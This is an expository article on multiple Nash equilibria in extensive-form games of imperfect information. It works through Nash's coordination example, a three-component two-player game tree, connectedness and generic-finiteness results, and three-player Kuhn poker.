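# Multiple Nash equilibria with different payoffs in games of imperfect information

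## Game trees, hidden information and Nash equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which decision-makers, called players, make choices that affect one another. Game theorists usually represent choices made in sequence as an extensive-form game, which is a tree of moves with payoffs at the end points and a record of what each player knows when moving. In a game of imperfect information, at least one player has to move without knowing everything that has happened so far, as in poker, where players can't see each other's hands. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium. Many have several, and the players may earn very different amounts in each, so finding one is often not enough to predict what will happen.

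### The tree and what each player knows

A game tree starts at a single point, the root, and branches at every move. Either a player or chance makes each move, and the rules set the probabilities of chance moves. Farina (2024) explains the idea in *Foundations of extensive-form games* with Kuhn poker, a game small enough to draw in full. The deck holds a Jack, a Queen and a King. Chance deals one card to each of two players, so the root has six branches, each with probability 1/6. Player 1 checks or bets a dollar, player 2 replies, and after at most one more decision the game reaches an end point, where one player has won one or two dollars from the other.

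Player 1 sees only his own card. If he holds the Queen, he cannot tell whether he is at the point of the tree where player 2 has the King or the point where she has the Jack. These two points form an information set, which is a group of decision points that the player to move cannot tell apart. The player makes one choice for the whole set, so the same moves must be available at every point in it. If every information set contains a single point, the game has perfect information.

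The mathematician Harold Kuhn introduced information sets in a 1953 paper (Savani and von Stengel, 2014, *Game Theory Explorer*). The idea was not obvious. Kuhn recalled at a Nobel seminar in honour of John Nash that John von Neumann, the founder of game theory, had thought a practical geometric version of the extensive form impossible (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994, *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*).

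Most of the theory also assumes perfect recall, meaning that no player forgets their own earlier moves or anything they once knew. If two points in the tree are in the same information set, the player must have made the same moves on the path from the root to each, because a player who remembered making different moves could tell the points apart. Bonanno (2015) draws two trees that violate this condition. In one, a player chooses twice but has forgotten the first choice by the time of the second. In the other, a player cannot remember whether she has already moved.

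### A tree with one hidden move

A game with only two players who each choose once can include a hidden move. Player 1 chooses *a* or *b*. Player 2 then chooses α or β without seeing his choice, so her two decision points, one after *a* and one after *b*, form a single information set. The payoffs below come from an example in *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951). Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

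| | Player 2: α | Player 2: β |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: *a*** | 1, 2 | −1, −4 |
| **Player 1: *b*** | −4, −1 | 2, 1 |

Nash presented the game as simultaneous choices. Since player 2 learns nothing before she moves, the order of moves makes no difference, and the tree and the table describe the same game. Both players want to end up at *a*α or *b*β because a mismatch hurts them both, but player 1 prefers *b*β and player 2 prefers *a*α.

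A pure strategy specifies one move at each of a player's information sets. Here each player has only two pure strategies. In Kuhn poker each player has six information sets with two moves at each, which makes 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies, and each additional information set with two moves doubles that number.

Players can also randomise, in two ways. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy, and the player draws a whole plan before the game starts and then follows it. A behaviour strategy assigns a probability to each move at each information set, so the player randomises during play. A behaviour strategy is far more compact, taking six numbers in Kuhn poker where a mixed strategy takes 63. Kuhn proved that under perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a corresponding behaviour strategy that leads to each end point with the same probability, whatever the other players do,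 and that the reverse also holds. *Foundations of Extensive Form Games* (Sakos, 2025) treats this result as central to the theory.

Mixed and behaviour strategies are no longer equivalent when a player forgets his own earlier choices. Suppose a player chooses left or right twice and has forgotten the first choice when he makes the second. If he tosses a coin before the start to pick either "left, left" or "right, right", his two choices always match and each side is equally likely. No behaviour strategy can achieve this, because he has to use the same probabilities at the second choice whatever he did first.

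### Best responses and the indifference condition

An expected payoff is the average of the payoffs at the end points, weighted by how likely play is to arrive at each. Let *p* be the probability that player 1 chooses *a*, and *q* the probability that player 2 chooses α. Player 1 can then expect

- from *a*: 1·*q* − 1·(1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1
- from *b*: −4·*q* + 2·(1 − *q*) = 2 − 6*q*

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against what the others are doing. The two lines cross at *q* = 3/8. Player 1's only best response is *a* when *q* is above 3/8 and *b* when it is below. At 3/8 both give him the same expected payoff, so any mixture of them is also a best response. For player 2, α gives an expected payoff of 3*p* − 1 and β gives 1 − 5*p*, so she prefers α when *p* is above 1/4 and β when it is below.

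A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others. This game has three. At (*a*, α), switching alone would lower player 1's payoff from 1 to −4 and player 2's from 2 to −4. At (*b*, β), it would lower player 1's payoff from 2 to −1 and player 2's from 1 to −1. In the third equilibrium, both players randomize.

The third can be found using the fact that a mixture's payoff is the average of its moves' payoffs. If one move in the mixture had a lower payoff than another, the player could do better by shifting probability from the first to the second. So in equilibrium, all the moves a player mixes must have the same payoff, and no unused move can have a higher one. This is the indifference condition. Nash gave it as a necessary and sufficient test for equilibrium, and *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (von Stengel, 2002) builds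 the standard two-player algorithms on it.

Player 2 mixes only if α and β give her the same payoff, 3*p* − 1 = 1 − 5*p*, so *p* = 1/4. Player 1 mixes only if 2*q* − 1 = 2 − 6*q*, so *q* = 3/8. Each player's probabilities therefore depend on the *other* player's payoffs. If player 1's payoff at *b*β rises from 2 to 10, he still plays *b* three times in four in the mixed equilibrium, because player 2's payoffs haven't changed. But *q* rises from 3/8 to 11/16, so player 2 plays β less often, even though player 1 would now like that move more.

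With the original numbers, the players mismatch with probability 14/32 in the mixed equilibrium, and each has an expected payoff of −1/4, well below what either would get at *a*α or *b*β.

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved in about a page that every finite game has an equilibrium, and his 1951 paper gave a second proof that is easier to picture. The second proof starts with any combination of mixed strategies, one for each player. Each pure strategy is assigned a gain, which is the amount by which it would raise its player's payoff above that of the current mixture, or zero if it would not raise it. Each player's probabilities then shift towards the strategies with positive gains. This adjustment is continuous and maps every combination of mixed strategies to a combination of mixed strategies, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one combination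 unchanged. No player can gain by switching from that combination. Every mixture uses at least one pure strategy that does no better than the mixture's average, so that strategy's gain is zero, and if any other strategy had a positive gain, the adjustment would have lowered the zero-gain strategy's probability.

The proof puts no upper limit on the number of equilibria. Nash ended his 1950 paper by observing that in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, "but this need not occur in general".

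### Backward induction and where it stalls

If player 2 sees player 1's choice before she moves, her information set splits into two single points and the tree has perfect information. Eric van Damme made this change to the same example in Kuhn and colleagues. Such a tree can be solved by backward induction, which starts from the end. After *a*, player 2 prefers α (2 against −4). After *b*, she prefers β (1 against −1). Player 1 can work this out, so he expects 1 from *a* and 2 from *b*. He plays *b*, which gives him 2 and player 2 1.

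The method works because one can solve the last subgames of the tree without looking at the rest. In Bonanno's definition, a subgame begins at a decision point that is alone in its information set, contains everything that follows, and never includes only part of an information set. Once player 2 can see the first move, each of her two decision points starts a subgame.

If player 1's move is hidden again, the subgames disappear. Player 2 prefers α at one of her decision points and β at the other, but she must make the same choice at both. The right choice depends on how likely player 1 is to have played *a*, which depends on what he expects her to do, and that is what she is trying to work out. No final part of the game can be solved first, so an analyst has to find both strategies together, as in the calculation of *p* and *q* above. Larger trees often contain some proper subgames, and backward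 induction still helps there, but it cannot proceed where an information set joins branches.

### Profiles, outcomes and payoffs

The version with the visible move also shows why it helps to distinguish strategy profiles, outcomes and payoffs. A strategy profile lists one strategy for each player. The outcome is the probability distribution over end points that the profile produces, and the payoffs are the amounts the players expect from that outcome. Different profiles can produce the same outcome because a strategy includes plans for situations that never arise.

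Suppose player 1 plays *b* and player 2 answers *b* with β. Her plan after *a* doesn't affect the result, because play never gets there. It also gives player 1 no reason to switch, because he gets at most 1 from *a* and already gets 2. Every possible plan after *a* therefore gives a Nash equilibrium, so there are infinitely many equilibria with the same outcome.

In a second family of Nash equilibria, player 1 plays *a*, player 2 answers α, and she plans to answer *b* with α at least one time in six. Switching to *b* would then give player 1 an expected payoff of at most 2 − 6 × 1/6 = 1, which he already gets. These equilibria pay 1 to player 1 and 2 to player 2, instead of 2 and 1. They depend on a threat that player 2 would not want to carry out. Van Damme uses the case to motivate refinements, which are stricter definitions that discard some Nash equilibria. Each family forms a connected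 set, called a component, and the two components are separate.

The number of equilibrium payoffs may depend on what the players can observe. In a game that Savani and von Stengel take from the economist Kyle Bagwell, player 1 chooses T or B and player 2 chooses *l* or *r*. The payoffs, with player 1's first, are 5, 2 at T*l*; 3, 1 at T*r*; 6, 3 at B*l*; and 4, 4 at B*r*. If player 2 cannot see the first move, B is better for player 1 whatever she does, she answers with *r*, and the only equilibrium pays 4 to each. If she can see it, backward induction leads to T*l*, with payoffs of 5 and 2. B*r* is still a Nash equilibrium outcome, provided she plans to answer T with *r* at least half the time. Letting player 2 see the first move therefore adds equilibria in which she earns half as much.

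### What several equilibria leave open

Nash argued in his doctoral thesis that rational players should be in equilibrium. He reasoned that a rational prediction of play should be unique, that players should be able to deduce it themselves, and that knowing it should give none of them a reason to deviate. Only a Nash equilibrium can meet the last requirement. But as van Damme points out in Kuhn and colleagues, the argument assumes uniqueness, which a game with several equilibria does not provide.

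In the tree with the hidden move, both players can lose by aiming for different equilibria. If player 1 plays *b*, hoping for *b*β, and player 2 plays α, hoping for *a*α, they get −4 and −1, even though each strategy is part of an equilibrium. Nash called a game solvable only if players can combine strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium, and he labelled this example "unsolvable". He also defined a player's upper and lower values as the highest and lowest payoffs in any equilibrium, which here are 2 and −1/4 for both players. The worst equilibrium gives player 1 no more than the average payoff of −1/4 that player 1 can guarantee, whatever player 2 does, by playing *a* with probability 3/4.

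Nash did add that "empirical tests show a tendency toward" (*a*, α), without saying what the tests were. The thesis also offers a second interpretation of equilibrium, which does not require players to reason their way to a unique answer. Large populations play the game repeatedly, participants learn from experience which moves give higher payoffs, and an equilibrium is a state in which their average behaviour has settled. Having several equilibria is not a problem under this interpretation, since a population could settle at any of the stable ones, though an outsider who does not know the population's past still cannot say which.

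So a player who has computed all three equilibria of this small tree still does not know whether to choose *a* or *b*, and an analyst cannot say whether player 1 will earn 2, 1 or −1/4. It is unclear what it means to solve a game that has several equilibria with different payoffs.

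## A two-player game with three separate sets of equilibria

The players in Nash's example disagree about which equilibrium is best, but the theory can leave the choice open even when players agree. *Computing normal form perfect equilibria for extensive two-person games* (von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman, 2002) demonstrates an algorithm on a game tree with eight end points. The game has three separate sets of equilibria, one of which gives both players higher payoffs than the other two. It is small enough to solve completely by hand.

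### The tree

Player 1 moves first and chooses L or R. If he chooses L, player 2 moves next. If he chooses R, he moves again and chooses S or T. After T, player 2 moves. After S, chance goes left or right with equal probability, and then player 2 moves. Player 2 has two information sets. She chooses between *a* and *b* at one, called the "*a*/*b* set", and between *c* and *d* at the other, called the "*c*/*d* set". Player 1's payoff comes first in each pair.

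| Player 1's moves | Chance | Player 2 is at | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | no move | the *a*/*b* set | *a*: 11, 3; *b*: 3, 0 |
| R, then S | left (1/2) | the *a*/*b* set | *a*: 0, 0; *b*: 0, 10 |
| R, then S | right (1/2) | the *c*/*d* set | *c*: 0, 4; *d*: 24, 0 |
| R, then T | no move | the *c*/*d* set | *c*: 6, 0; *d*: 0, 1 |

Player 2 knows which of her two information sets she is at, but not how play got there. Play reaches the *a*/*b* set if player 1 chooses L, or if he chooses S and chance goes left. It reaches the *c*/*d* set if he chooses T, or if he chooses S and chance goes right.

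After L, the players' interests align because both prefer *a* to *b*. At the *c*/*d* set, their interests conflict. If player 2 plays *c*, player 1 prefers T to S. If he plays T, she prefers *d*. If she plays *d*, he prefers S, and if he plays S, she prefers *c*. Because these preferences form a cycle, their choices are stable only if both players randomise.

### Best responses

Let α be the probability that player 2 plays *a*, and γ the probability that she plays *c*. (In Nash's example α was the name of a move. Here it is a probability.) Player 1 can then expect

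- from L: 11α + 3(1 − α) = 3 + 8α
- from S: ½ × 0 + ½ × 24(1 − γ) = 12(1 − γ)
- from T: 6γ

When chance goes left, S gives player 1 a payoff of 0 whatever player 2 does, so α affects only his payoff from L, and γ affects only his payoffs from S and T. The payoffs from S and T are equal when 12(1 − γ) = 6γ, which gives γ = 2/3, where both equal 4. He prefers S to T when γ is below 2/3 and T to S when it is above.

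Let P(L), P(S) and P(T) be the probabilities that player 1 plays L, plays R then S, and plays R then T, which add up to one. Player 2's payoff is the sum of what she earns at her two information sets, so she can work out each choice separately.

At the *a*/*b* set, player 2 gets 3 from choosing *a* if player 1 chose L and nothing otherwise, so *a* contributes 3·P(L) to her expected payoff. She gets 10 from choosing *b* only if player 1 chose S and chance went left, so *b* contributes 5·P(S). She therefore prefers *a* when 3·P(L) > 5·P(S) and *b* when 3·P(L) < 5·P(S).

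At the *c*/*d* information set, *c* contributes ½·4·P(S) = 2·P(S) and *d* contributes P(T), so she prefers *c* when 2·P(S) > P(T).

If play never reaches one of her information sets, both sides of the comparison there are zero, so any plan is a best response at that set.

### Going through the combinations

Player 1 uses at least one of L, S and T with positive probability, which makes seven possible combinations. Four of them fail the indifference condition:

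- **Only S.** Player 2 answers with *b* and *c*. S then pays player 1 nothing, and he would switch to T, which pays 6.
- **Only T.** She answers with *d*. T then pays nothing, and he would switch to S, which pays 12.
- **L and S.** Only S can lead to the *c*/*d* set, so she plays *c* there. S then pays nothing, while L pays at least 3.
- **L and T.** Only T can lead to the *c*/*d* set, so she plays *d* there, and T pays nothing. Only L can lead to the *a*/*b* set, so she plays *a* there, and L pays 11.

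All four fail because of the circle at the *c*/*d* set. If player 1 uses exactly one of S and T, player 2 knows which one he played and chooses the reply that makes it worthless to him. So in equilibrium he must use both or neither.

Suppose player 1 plays only L. Player 2 then plays *a* for certain, because 3 × 1 is greater than 5 × 0, and player 1 gets 11. Play never reaches the *c*/*d* set, so player 2 can plan any γ there that gives player 1 no reason to switch. T gives player 1 at most 6. S gives 12(1 − γ), which is no more than 11 if γ is at least 1/12. Every γ from 1/12 to 1 therefore gives an equilibrium.

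Suppose player 1 mixes only S and T. Only S can lead to the *a*/*b* information set, so player 2 plays *b* there and α = 0. Player 1 mixes S and T only if γ = 2/3, and player 2 mixes *c* and *d* only if 2·P(S) = P(T), so player 1 plays S with probability 1/3 and T with probability 2/3. S and T each give him a payoff of 4, and L would give him 3, so he has no reason to switch to L.

**L, S and T.** Indifference between S and T again requires γ = 2/3 and gives a payoff of 4. L must also give 4, so 3 + 8α = 4 and α = 1/8. Player 2 now mixes at both of her information sets, so 3·P(L) = 5·P(S) and 2·P(S) = P(T). Since the three probabilities sum to one, the only solution is P(L) = 5/14, P(S) = 3/14 and P(T) = 6/14.

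No other equilibria exist. The list below names each component after the moves that player 1 uses in it.

| Component | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | L for certain | *a* for certain; *c* with any probability from 1/12 to 1 | 11, 3 |
| ST | S 1/3, T 2/3 | *b* for certain; *c* with probability 2/3 | 4, 7/3 |
| LST | L 5/14, S 3/14, T 6/14 | *a* with probability 1/8; *c* with probability 2/3 | 4, 3/2 |

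In the ST component, Player 2 earns 5 × 1/3 at the *a*/*b* set and 2 × 1/3 at the other set, for a total payoff of 7/3. In the LST component, she earns 15/14 and 6/14, for a total of 3/2.

*Two Sequence-Form Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Nash Equilibria* (Hou, 2026) uses the same tree as a test case and lists the same three sets with the same payoffs, but omits the derivation.

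### What keeps the players where they are

In the L component, player 2 believes that player 1 chooses L, so she plays *a*, which earns her 3, rather than *b*, which would earn her nothing. Player 1 gets 11. His only higher payoff in the tree is 24, which he gets if he plays S, chance goes right and she plays *d*. Playing S is worth up to 12 on average, but he stays with L because she plans to play *c* at least one time in twelve, which makes S no better than L.

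Whether L is an equilibrium move therefore depends on a plan that player 2 never carries out. If she plans *a* and *d*, and player 1 chooses L, play ends at the same point with the same payoffs of 11 and 3. But those strategies are not an equilibrium, because he could get 12 by switching to S. Whether *c* is a sensible plan at an information set that nobody expects to reach is a question for refinements that test equilibria by allowing for small mistakes.

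Von Stengel and colleagues found both ends of this range in a single computation. Their algorithm reaches L and *a*, and at its last step two tie-breaking rules give different answers, one with γ = 1 and the other with γ = 1/12. They attribute the tie to the shape of the tree, since player 2's *c*/*d* information set can't be reached after L, and no small change to the payoffs would alter that.

In the ST component, L gives player 1 only 3, because player 2 answers with *b*. Player 1 never chooses L, so when play reaches her *a*/*b* set, which happens one time in six, she concludes that he chose S and that chance went left. *b* then gives her 10. Her *b* is therefore a best response at an information set that play reaches, unlike the threat in van Damme's example. Play reaches both of her sets with positive probability, so she has no freedom in her plans, and the ST component is a single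 point.

The LST component is also a single point, but it is an equilibrium only because both players are exactly indifferent between the strategies they mix. Suppose player 1 keeps S and T in the ratio one to two, and player 2 keeps γ at 2/3. If α rises even slightly above 1/8, L becomes player 1's only best response. If P(L) rises above 5/14, *a* becomes player 2's only best response. Each increase favours the other, so the players move towards the L component. After a small shift in the opposite direction, they move towards the ST component. A component's index is an integer that measures its robustness, and von Stengel and colleagues find that the LST equilibrium has a negative index.

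### The gaps between the components

P(L) is 1 everywhere in the L component, 0 in the ST component and 5/14 in the LST component. A continuous path from one component to another would pass through values of P(L) in between, such as 0.2 or 0.7. No equilibrium has those values, so no path of equilibria joins any two components.

Within the L component, S becomes more attractive to player 1 as player 2 lowers γ towards 1/12, and at γ = 1/12 it pays 11, the same as L. He could then play S some of the time without losing anything. But if he did, play would sometimes reach player 2's *c*/*d* set. Since only S leads there, she would want to play *c* for certain, and S would then pay him nothing. The range therefore stops at 1/12, even though player 1 is indifferent there.

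The number of equilibria depends partly on whether one uses mixed or behaviour strategies, although there are three components either way. Hou uses mixed strategies over player 2's four complete plans: *a* with *c*, *a* with *d*, *b* with *c*, and *b* with *d*. For the LST component, Hou gives these plans probabilities of 1/12, 1/24, 7/12 and 7/24, which result when player 2 randomises separately at her two information sets. She could also link the two choices. With probabilities of 1/8, 0, 13/24 and 1/3, she still plays *a* one time in eight and *c* two times in three, and player 1 faces the same prospects. LST is therefore a line of equilibria in mixed strategies, of which Hou lists one point, but a single equilibrium in behaviour strategies. Von Stengel and colleagues prove that two mixed strategies of a player have the same effect on play, whatever the opponent does, exactly when they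 give the same probability to every sequence of that player's own moves.

Larger games can also have more equilibria than outcomes. Von Stengel and colleagues generated trees with random payoffs in which two players alternate and neither sees the other's latest move. They ran their algorithm on each game from 100 starting points. In trees with eight end points, it found an average of 1.2 different equilibria and 1.2 different outcomes per game. In trees with 512 end points, almost every start led to a new equilibrium, giving an average of 98.9 per game, but only 22.4 different outcomes. Many of the equilibria differed only in moves away from the path of play. The true number of outcomes could be higher, because the researchers did not try to find every equilibrium.

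### Aiming at different equilibria

Suppose each player has worked this out and must choose without talking to the other. Player 1 either plays L or mixes S and T with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. Player 2 plays either *a*, as in the L component, or *b*, as in the ST component. Their expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Player 2: *a* | Player 2: *b* |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: L** | 11, 3 | 3, 0 |
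| **Player 1: S 1/3, T 2/3** | 4, 2/3 | 4, 7/3 |

These figures hold for every γ. The mixture of S and T gives player 1 ⅓ × 12(1 − γ) + ⅔ × 6γ = 4, since the terms in γ cancel. Player 2 does equally well with *c* and *d* against that mixture.

Player 1 can thus guarantee himself 4, which is exactly what he gets in both of the worse components. If he aims for the L component and player 2 does not, he gets 3, so he risks losing 1 to gain 7. If they fail to match, player 2 is worse off than in either component. She gets 0 if she plays *b* against L, and 2/3 if she plays *a* against the mixture.

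Averaging the two components does not produce an equilibrium. Suppose that each player privately tosses a fair coin to decide which component to aim for. Then α is 1/2, so L gives player 1 a payoff of 7, while S and T still give him 4 if player 2 keeps γ at 2/3. He would rather play L every time than follow the coin. Player 2 would rather play *a* every time, because 3 × 1/2 is greater than 5 × 1/6. With the coins, the players aim for different components half the time, and their expected payoffs are 5.5 and 1.5. If they could coordinate on each component half the time, they would expect 7.5 and 8/3.

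A single coin that both players can see would achieve that split. After heads they play an equilibrium from the L component, after tails they play the ST equilibrium, and neither player wants to deviate in either case. Separate coins fail because they might land on different sides.

With γ at 2/3, one pair of private coins does work, with a different bias for each player. Player 1 is willing to toss only if player 2 plays *a* with probability 1/8, and player 2 is willing only if player 1 plays L with probability 5/14. These are the probabilities in the LST component, where the players mix the strategies of the other two components and each keeps the other indifferent. They then fail to match with probability 11/28, or about 39 per cent of the time, which is why player 2 earns only 3/2.

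### Why neither player can reach the best component alone

One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good for every player and better for at least one. The L component dominates the ST component because it is better for both players. The ST component dominates the LST component because it is better for player 2 and just as good for player 1.

In the ST component, both players would prefer to be in the L component, but they would have to switch together because either would lose by switching alone. If player 1 switched to L, player 2 would not see it. She would find herself at the *a*/*b* set, which she already expects to reach one time in six, and would conclude as usual that he had chosen S. She would play *b*, and he would get 3 instead of 4. If player 2 switched to *a* while player 1 still never chose L, she would give up the 10 that she earns from *b* when chance goes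 left, and her expected payoff would fall from 7/3 to 2/3.

Backward induction does not help here, because the tree has no proper subgame that can be solved first. In Bonanno's terminology, the whole game is trivially a subgame of itself, and a proper subgame must be smaller. The part of the tree that follows R, where player 1 chooses between S and T, is not a proper subgame even though he knows exactly where he is. It contains only one of the two decision points in player 2's *a*/*b* information set, and the other comes after L. A subgame cannot start at the chance move after S either, because it would split both of player 2's information sets. Nor can one start at any of her decision points, because each shares an information set with another.

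If player 2 could tell L apart from S, the part of the tree after R would be a proper subgame. Its only equilibrium mixes S and T, with *b* after S if chance goes left and γ = 2/3, and gives player 1 a payoff of 4. After L, player 2 would play *a*, which gives player 1 a payoff of 11, so by backward induction he would choose L. He could still receive only 4 in a Nash equilibrium, but only if player 2 planned to answer L with *b* with probability at least 7/8, a threat that would lower her payoff by 3 if she carried it out. In the original tree, she takes no such loss when she plays *b* in the ST component, because she correctly believes she is responding to S.

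## Why equilibria form connected sets, and when payoffs are constant within one

In the three-component game, one component is a line segment along which both players' payoffs are constant, and the other two are single points. Every finite game has finitely many components, and in almost every game tree, payoffs are constant within each component. The exceptions have measure zero, but they include some natural games, such as a small version of three-player poker.

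### Finitely many pieces

A strategy profile is an equilibrium if its probabilities are valid and no player gains by switching to a pure strategy. Expected payoffs are polynomials in these probabilities, so the conditions are finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. By a theorem of algebra, any set defined this way has finitely many connected pieces. Other equations can have infinitely many separate solutions, as sin(1/*x*) = 0 does between 0 and 1. *The Simple Geometry of Perfect Information Games* (Demichelis, Ritzberger and Swinkels, 2002) cites a 1986 paper by Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens for the result that equilibria form finitely many connected sets, and notes that it holds in behaviour strategies as well as in mixed strategies.

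With two players, the pieces have flat sides. Suppose we fix which pure strategies each player uses and which ones are best responses. Player 1's expected payoffs are linear in player 2's probabilities, so the conditions on player 2's strategy are linear and describe a polytope (a point, line segment, polygon or higher-dimensional equivalent). The conditions on player 1's strategy describe another polytope, and any strategy from one combined with any strategy from the other is an equilibrium. There are finitely many such choices of strategies and best responses, so the set of equilibria is a finite union of these pieces. A component consists of one piece or several that touch.

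Savani and von Stengel give an example in which a connected set of equilibria forms a ring. Two players each choose one of three options, and each loses 1 if they choose the same option and nothing otherwise. Any pair of different choices is an equilibrium, so there are six pure equilibria. If player 1 chooses the first option, player 2 can mix the second and third in any proportion, so a line segment of equilibria joins two of the six. Six such segments form the ring, and both players get 0 everywhere on it. In the only other equilibrium, both players choose each option with probability 1/3, which gives each an expected payoff of −1/3. Small changes to the payoffs can destroy the whole ring and leave only that equilibrium.

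### Why trees produce continua

Payoffs are generic if they have no special ties or coincidences. If every cell in a payoff table can vary separately, generic payoffs allow only finitely many equilibria. Litan, Marhuenda and Sudhölter (2015), in *Determinacy of equilibrium in outcome game forms*, credit Joachim Rosenmüller and Robert Wilson with proving this independently in 1971. The ring of equilibria above depends on six cells with payoffs of exactly 0.

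Game trees are different because they have ties that no change in payoffs can remove. The three-component game has eight end points, so it has 16 payoffs. Its table has three rows for player 1 and four columns for player 2's complete plans, so it has 12 cells and 24 numbers. If player 1 plays L, the plans "*a* with *c*" and "*a* with *d*" lead to the same end point, so both cells contain 11 and 3. Raising the 11 to 11.01 at that end point changes both cells. Every table that comes from this tree has these ties, though almost no other three-by-four table does.

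For trees, therefore, "generic" has to refer to the payoffs at the end points. Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, call these payoffs generic if they lie outside a certain set defined by polynomials, with a lower dimension than the space of all payoffs. Such a set is like a finite number of curves drawn in a square, where a point chosen at random from the square lands on a curve with probability zero.

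In the L component, player 2 can vary her plan for an unreached information set as long as it still deters player 1, and generic payoffs do not remove this freedom. With more than two players, the set of such plans can have a curved boundary. Demichelis and colleagues give an example with perfect information in which player 1 can end the game at once, with payoffs (5, 0, 0) to the three players in order, or pass the move to player 2. Player 2 can end the game with payoffs (0, 3, 3) or pass the move to player 3, who chooses between (9, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 1). Player 2 gets at most 2 if she passes, so she would end the game if play reached her. Player 1 therefore never passes in equilibrium, and every equilibrium gives payoffs (5, 0, 0).

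Players 2 and 3 never move, so they can have any plans that do not give player 1 a reason to pass. Let *s* be the probability that player 2 would end the game and *t* the probability that player 3 would choose 9, 1, 2. Player 1's expected payoff from passing is (1 − *s*)(1 + 8*t*), which must be no more than 5. Both *s* = 0 with *t* = 1/2 and *s* = 4/9 with *t* = 1 satisfy this. Halfway between them, at *s* = 2/9 and *t* = 3/4, passing would give player 1 about 5.44, so that combination is not an equilibrium. A straight line between two points of the component can therefore leave it, even though the component is connected.

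It has no holes, however. Demichelis and colleagues prove that with perfect information and generic payoffs, every component can be shrunk continuously to a single point without leaving the component. A ring can't be shrunk this way. They also prove that if such a game has only two players, every component is convex, so it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

### One outcome per component

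The central theorem, which also covers games of imperfect information, is that for generic payoffs at the end points, a finite game tree with perfect recall has only finitely many equilibrium outcomes. David Kreps and Robert Wilson proved it in 1982, and Govindan and Wilson (2001) gave a five-page proof in *Direct Proofs of Generic Finiteness of Nash Equilibrium Outcomes*.

Payoffs are constant within a component if the game has only finitely many equilibrium outcomes. The outcome changes continuously with the players' strategies, so it cannot jump from one outcome to another along a path of equilibria. All equilibria in a component therefore have the same outcome, and equilibria with different payoffs must lie in different components.

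Counting equations and unknowns is one way to see why the theorem is true. Suppose we fix which moves the players use with positive probability. There are finitely many ways to do this, so it is enough to look at one. If a player mixes *k* moves at an information set that play reaches, her probabilities there add up to one, so they involve *k* − 1 unknowns. She must be indifferent among the *k* moves, which gives *k* − 1 equations. As long as players use only the fixed moves, play stays on the path, so the equations contain no probabilities from off the path. Along the whole path, there are as many equations as unknowns.

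That isn't enough, because some of the equations might be redundant. Generic payoffs rule this out. Each equation compares two of a player's moves, and adding the same amount to that player's payoffs at every end point after one of the moves shifts the comparison. It doesn't affect comparisons at the player's later information sets, because all the moves there gain equally. One can therefore work backwards from each player's last information sets, adjusting each equation without disturbing those already adjusted. This uses perfect recall, which puts a player's information sets in a consistent order.

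For any given probabilities, each equation removes one dimension from the set of payoffs for which those probabilities work. The set of all pairs of payoffs and path probabilities that satisfy the equations has the same dimension as the set of payoffs alone, because the unknowns add as many dimensions as the equations remove. If typical payoffs allowed a continuum of solutions, the set of pairs would have at least one more dimension. Typical payoffs therefore allow only isolated solutions, and since the equations are polynomials, there are finitely many.

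In the LST component of the three-component game, each player mixes two moves at each of two information sets, which gives four unknowns and four equations. The L component has no unknowns on the equilibrium path, and the free probability of *c* appears only in an inequality.

With two players, components and outcomes match one to one, because no two components share an outcome. Suppose that (*x*, *y*) and (*x*′, *y*′) are equilibria with the same outcome. Then *x* and *x*′ agree at every information set that play reaches, and so do *y* and *y*′. If player 1 uses *x* and player 2 uses *y*′, the outcome is therefore the same again. Against *y*′, player 1 earns as much from *x* as from *x*′, which is a best response, so *x* is a best response too. By the same reasoning, *y*′ is a best response to *x*. The players can combine strategies from either equilibrium, or mix them, and remain in equilibrium.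 This gives a path of equilibria from one to the other, so both belong to the same component. Demichelis and colleagues use a similar argument for perfect information, but it also works when moves are hidden.

With three players, combining strategies from different equilibria need not give an equilibrium, even if all the equilibria have the same outcome. In the tree where player 1 can end the game at once, combining *s* = 0 from one equilibrium with *t* = 1 from another would let player 1 earn 9 by passing. The other two players deter player 1 from passing only if their plans are coordinated, even though neither plan is carried out in equilibrium.

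### Payoffs that vary in three-player poker

Payoffs can vary within a component when a player gets the same payoff at different end points of the game. Suppose that each of two players secretly decides whether the other receives $0 or $5. Neither player's choice affects his own payoff, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium. These equilibria form a single component, whose payoffs include every pair of amounts from $0 to $5. If giving the other player $5 costs even one cent, this variation disappears, because the only equilibrium is for both players to give nothing.

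A less artificial case is three-player Kuhn poker, which Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013) analysed in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*. The deck has four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card, so there are 24 equally likely deals. The players take turns to check or bet one chip. Once someone bets, the other two either call, by adding a chip, or fold. The player with the highest card among those who have not folded wins the pot.

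Each player has 16 information sets with two moves at each, so a strategy profile consists of 48 probabilities. Szafron and colleagues show that 21 of them have only one sensible value. For example, a player always calls with the 4 and never calls with the 1. For the rest, they studied solutions that a learning algorithm had produced from different random starts, guessed a general formula and proved that it gives equilibria.

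In all of these equilibria, player 1 begins by checking. The important variable is then how often player 2 bets with a weak card. Let β be the larger of her probabilities of betting with the 1 and with the 2. β ranges from 0 to 1/4. The expected payoffs, in chips per hand, are as follows.

| | General formula | β = 0 | β = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | −(1/2 + β)/24 | −1/48 | −1/32 |
| **Player 2** | −1/48 | −1/48 | −1/48 |
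| **Player 3** | (1 + β)/24 | 1/24 | 5/96 |

Player 2 can thus move about ten chips from player 1 to player 3 over a thousand hands, without losing any herself and without leaving equilibrium.

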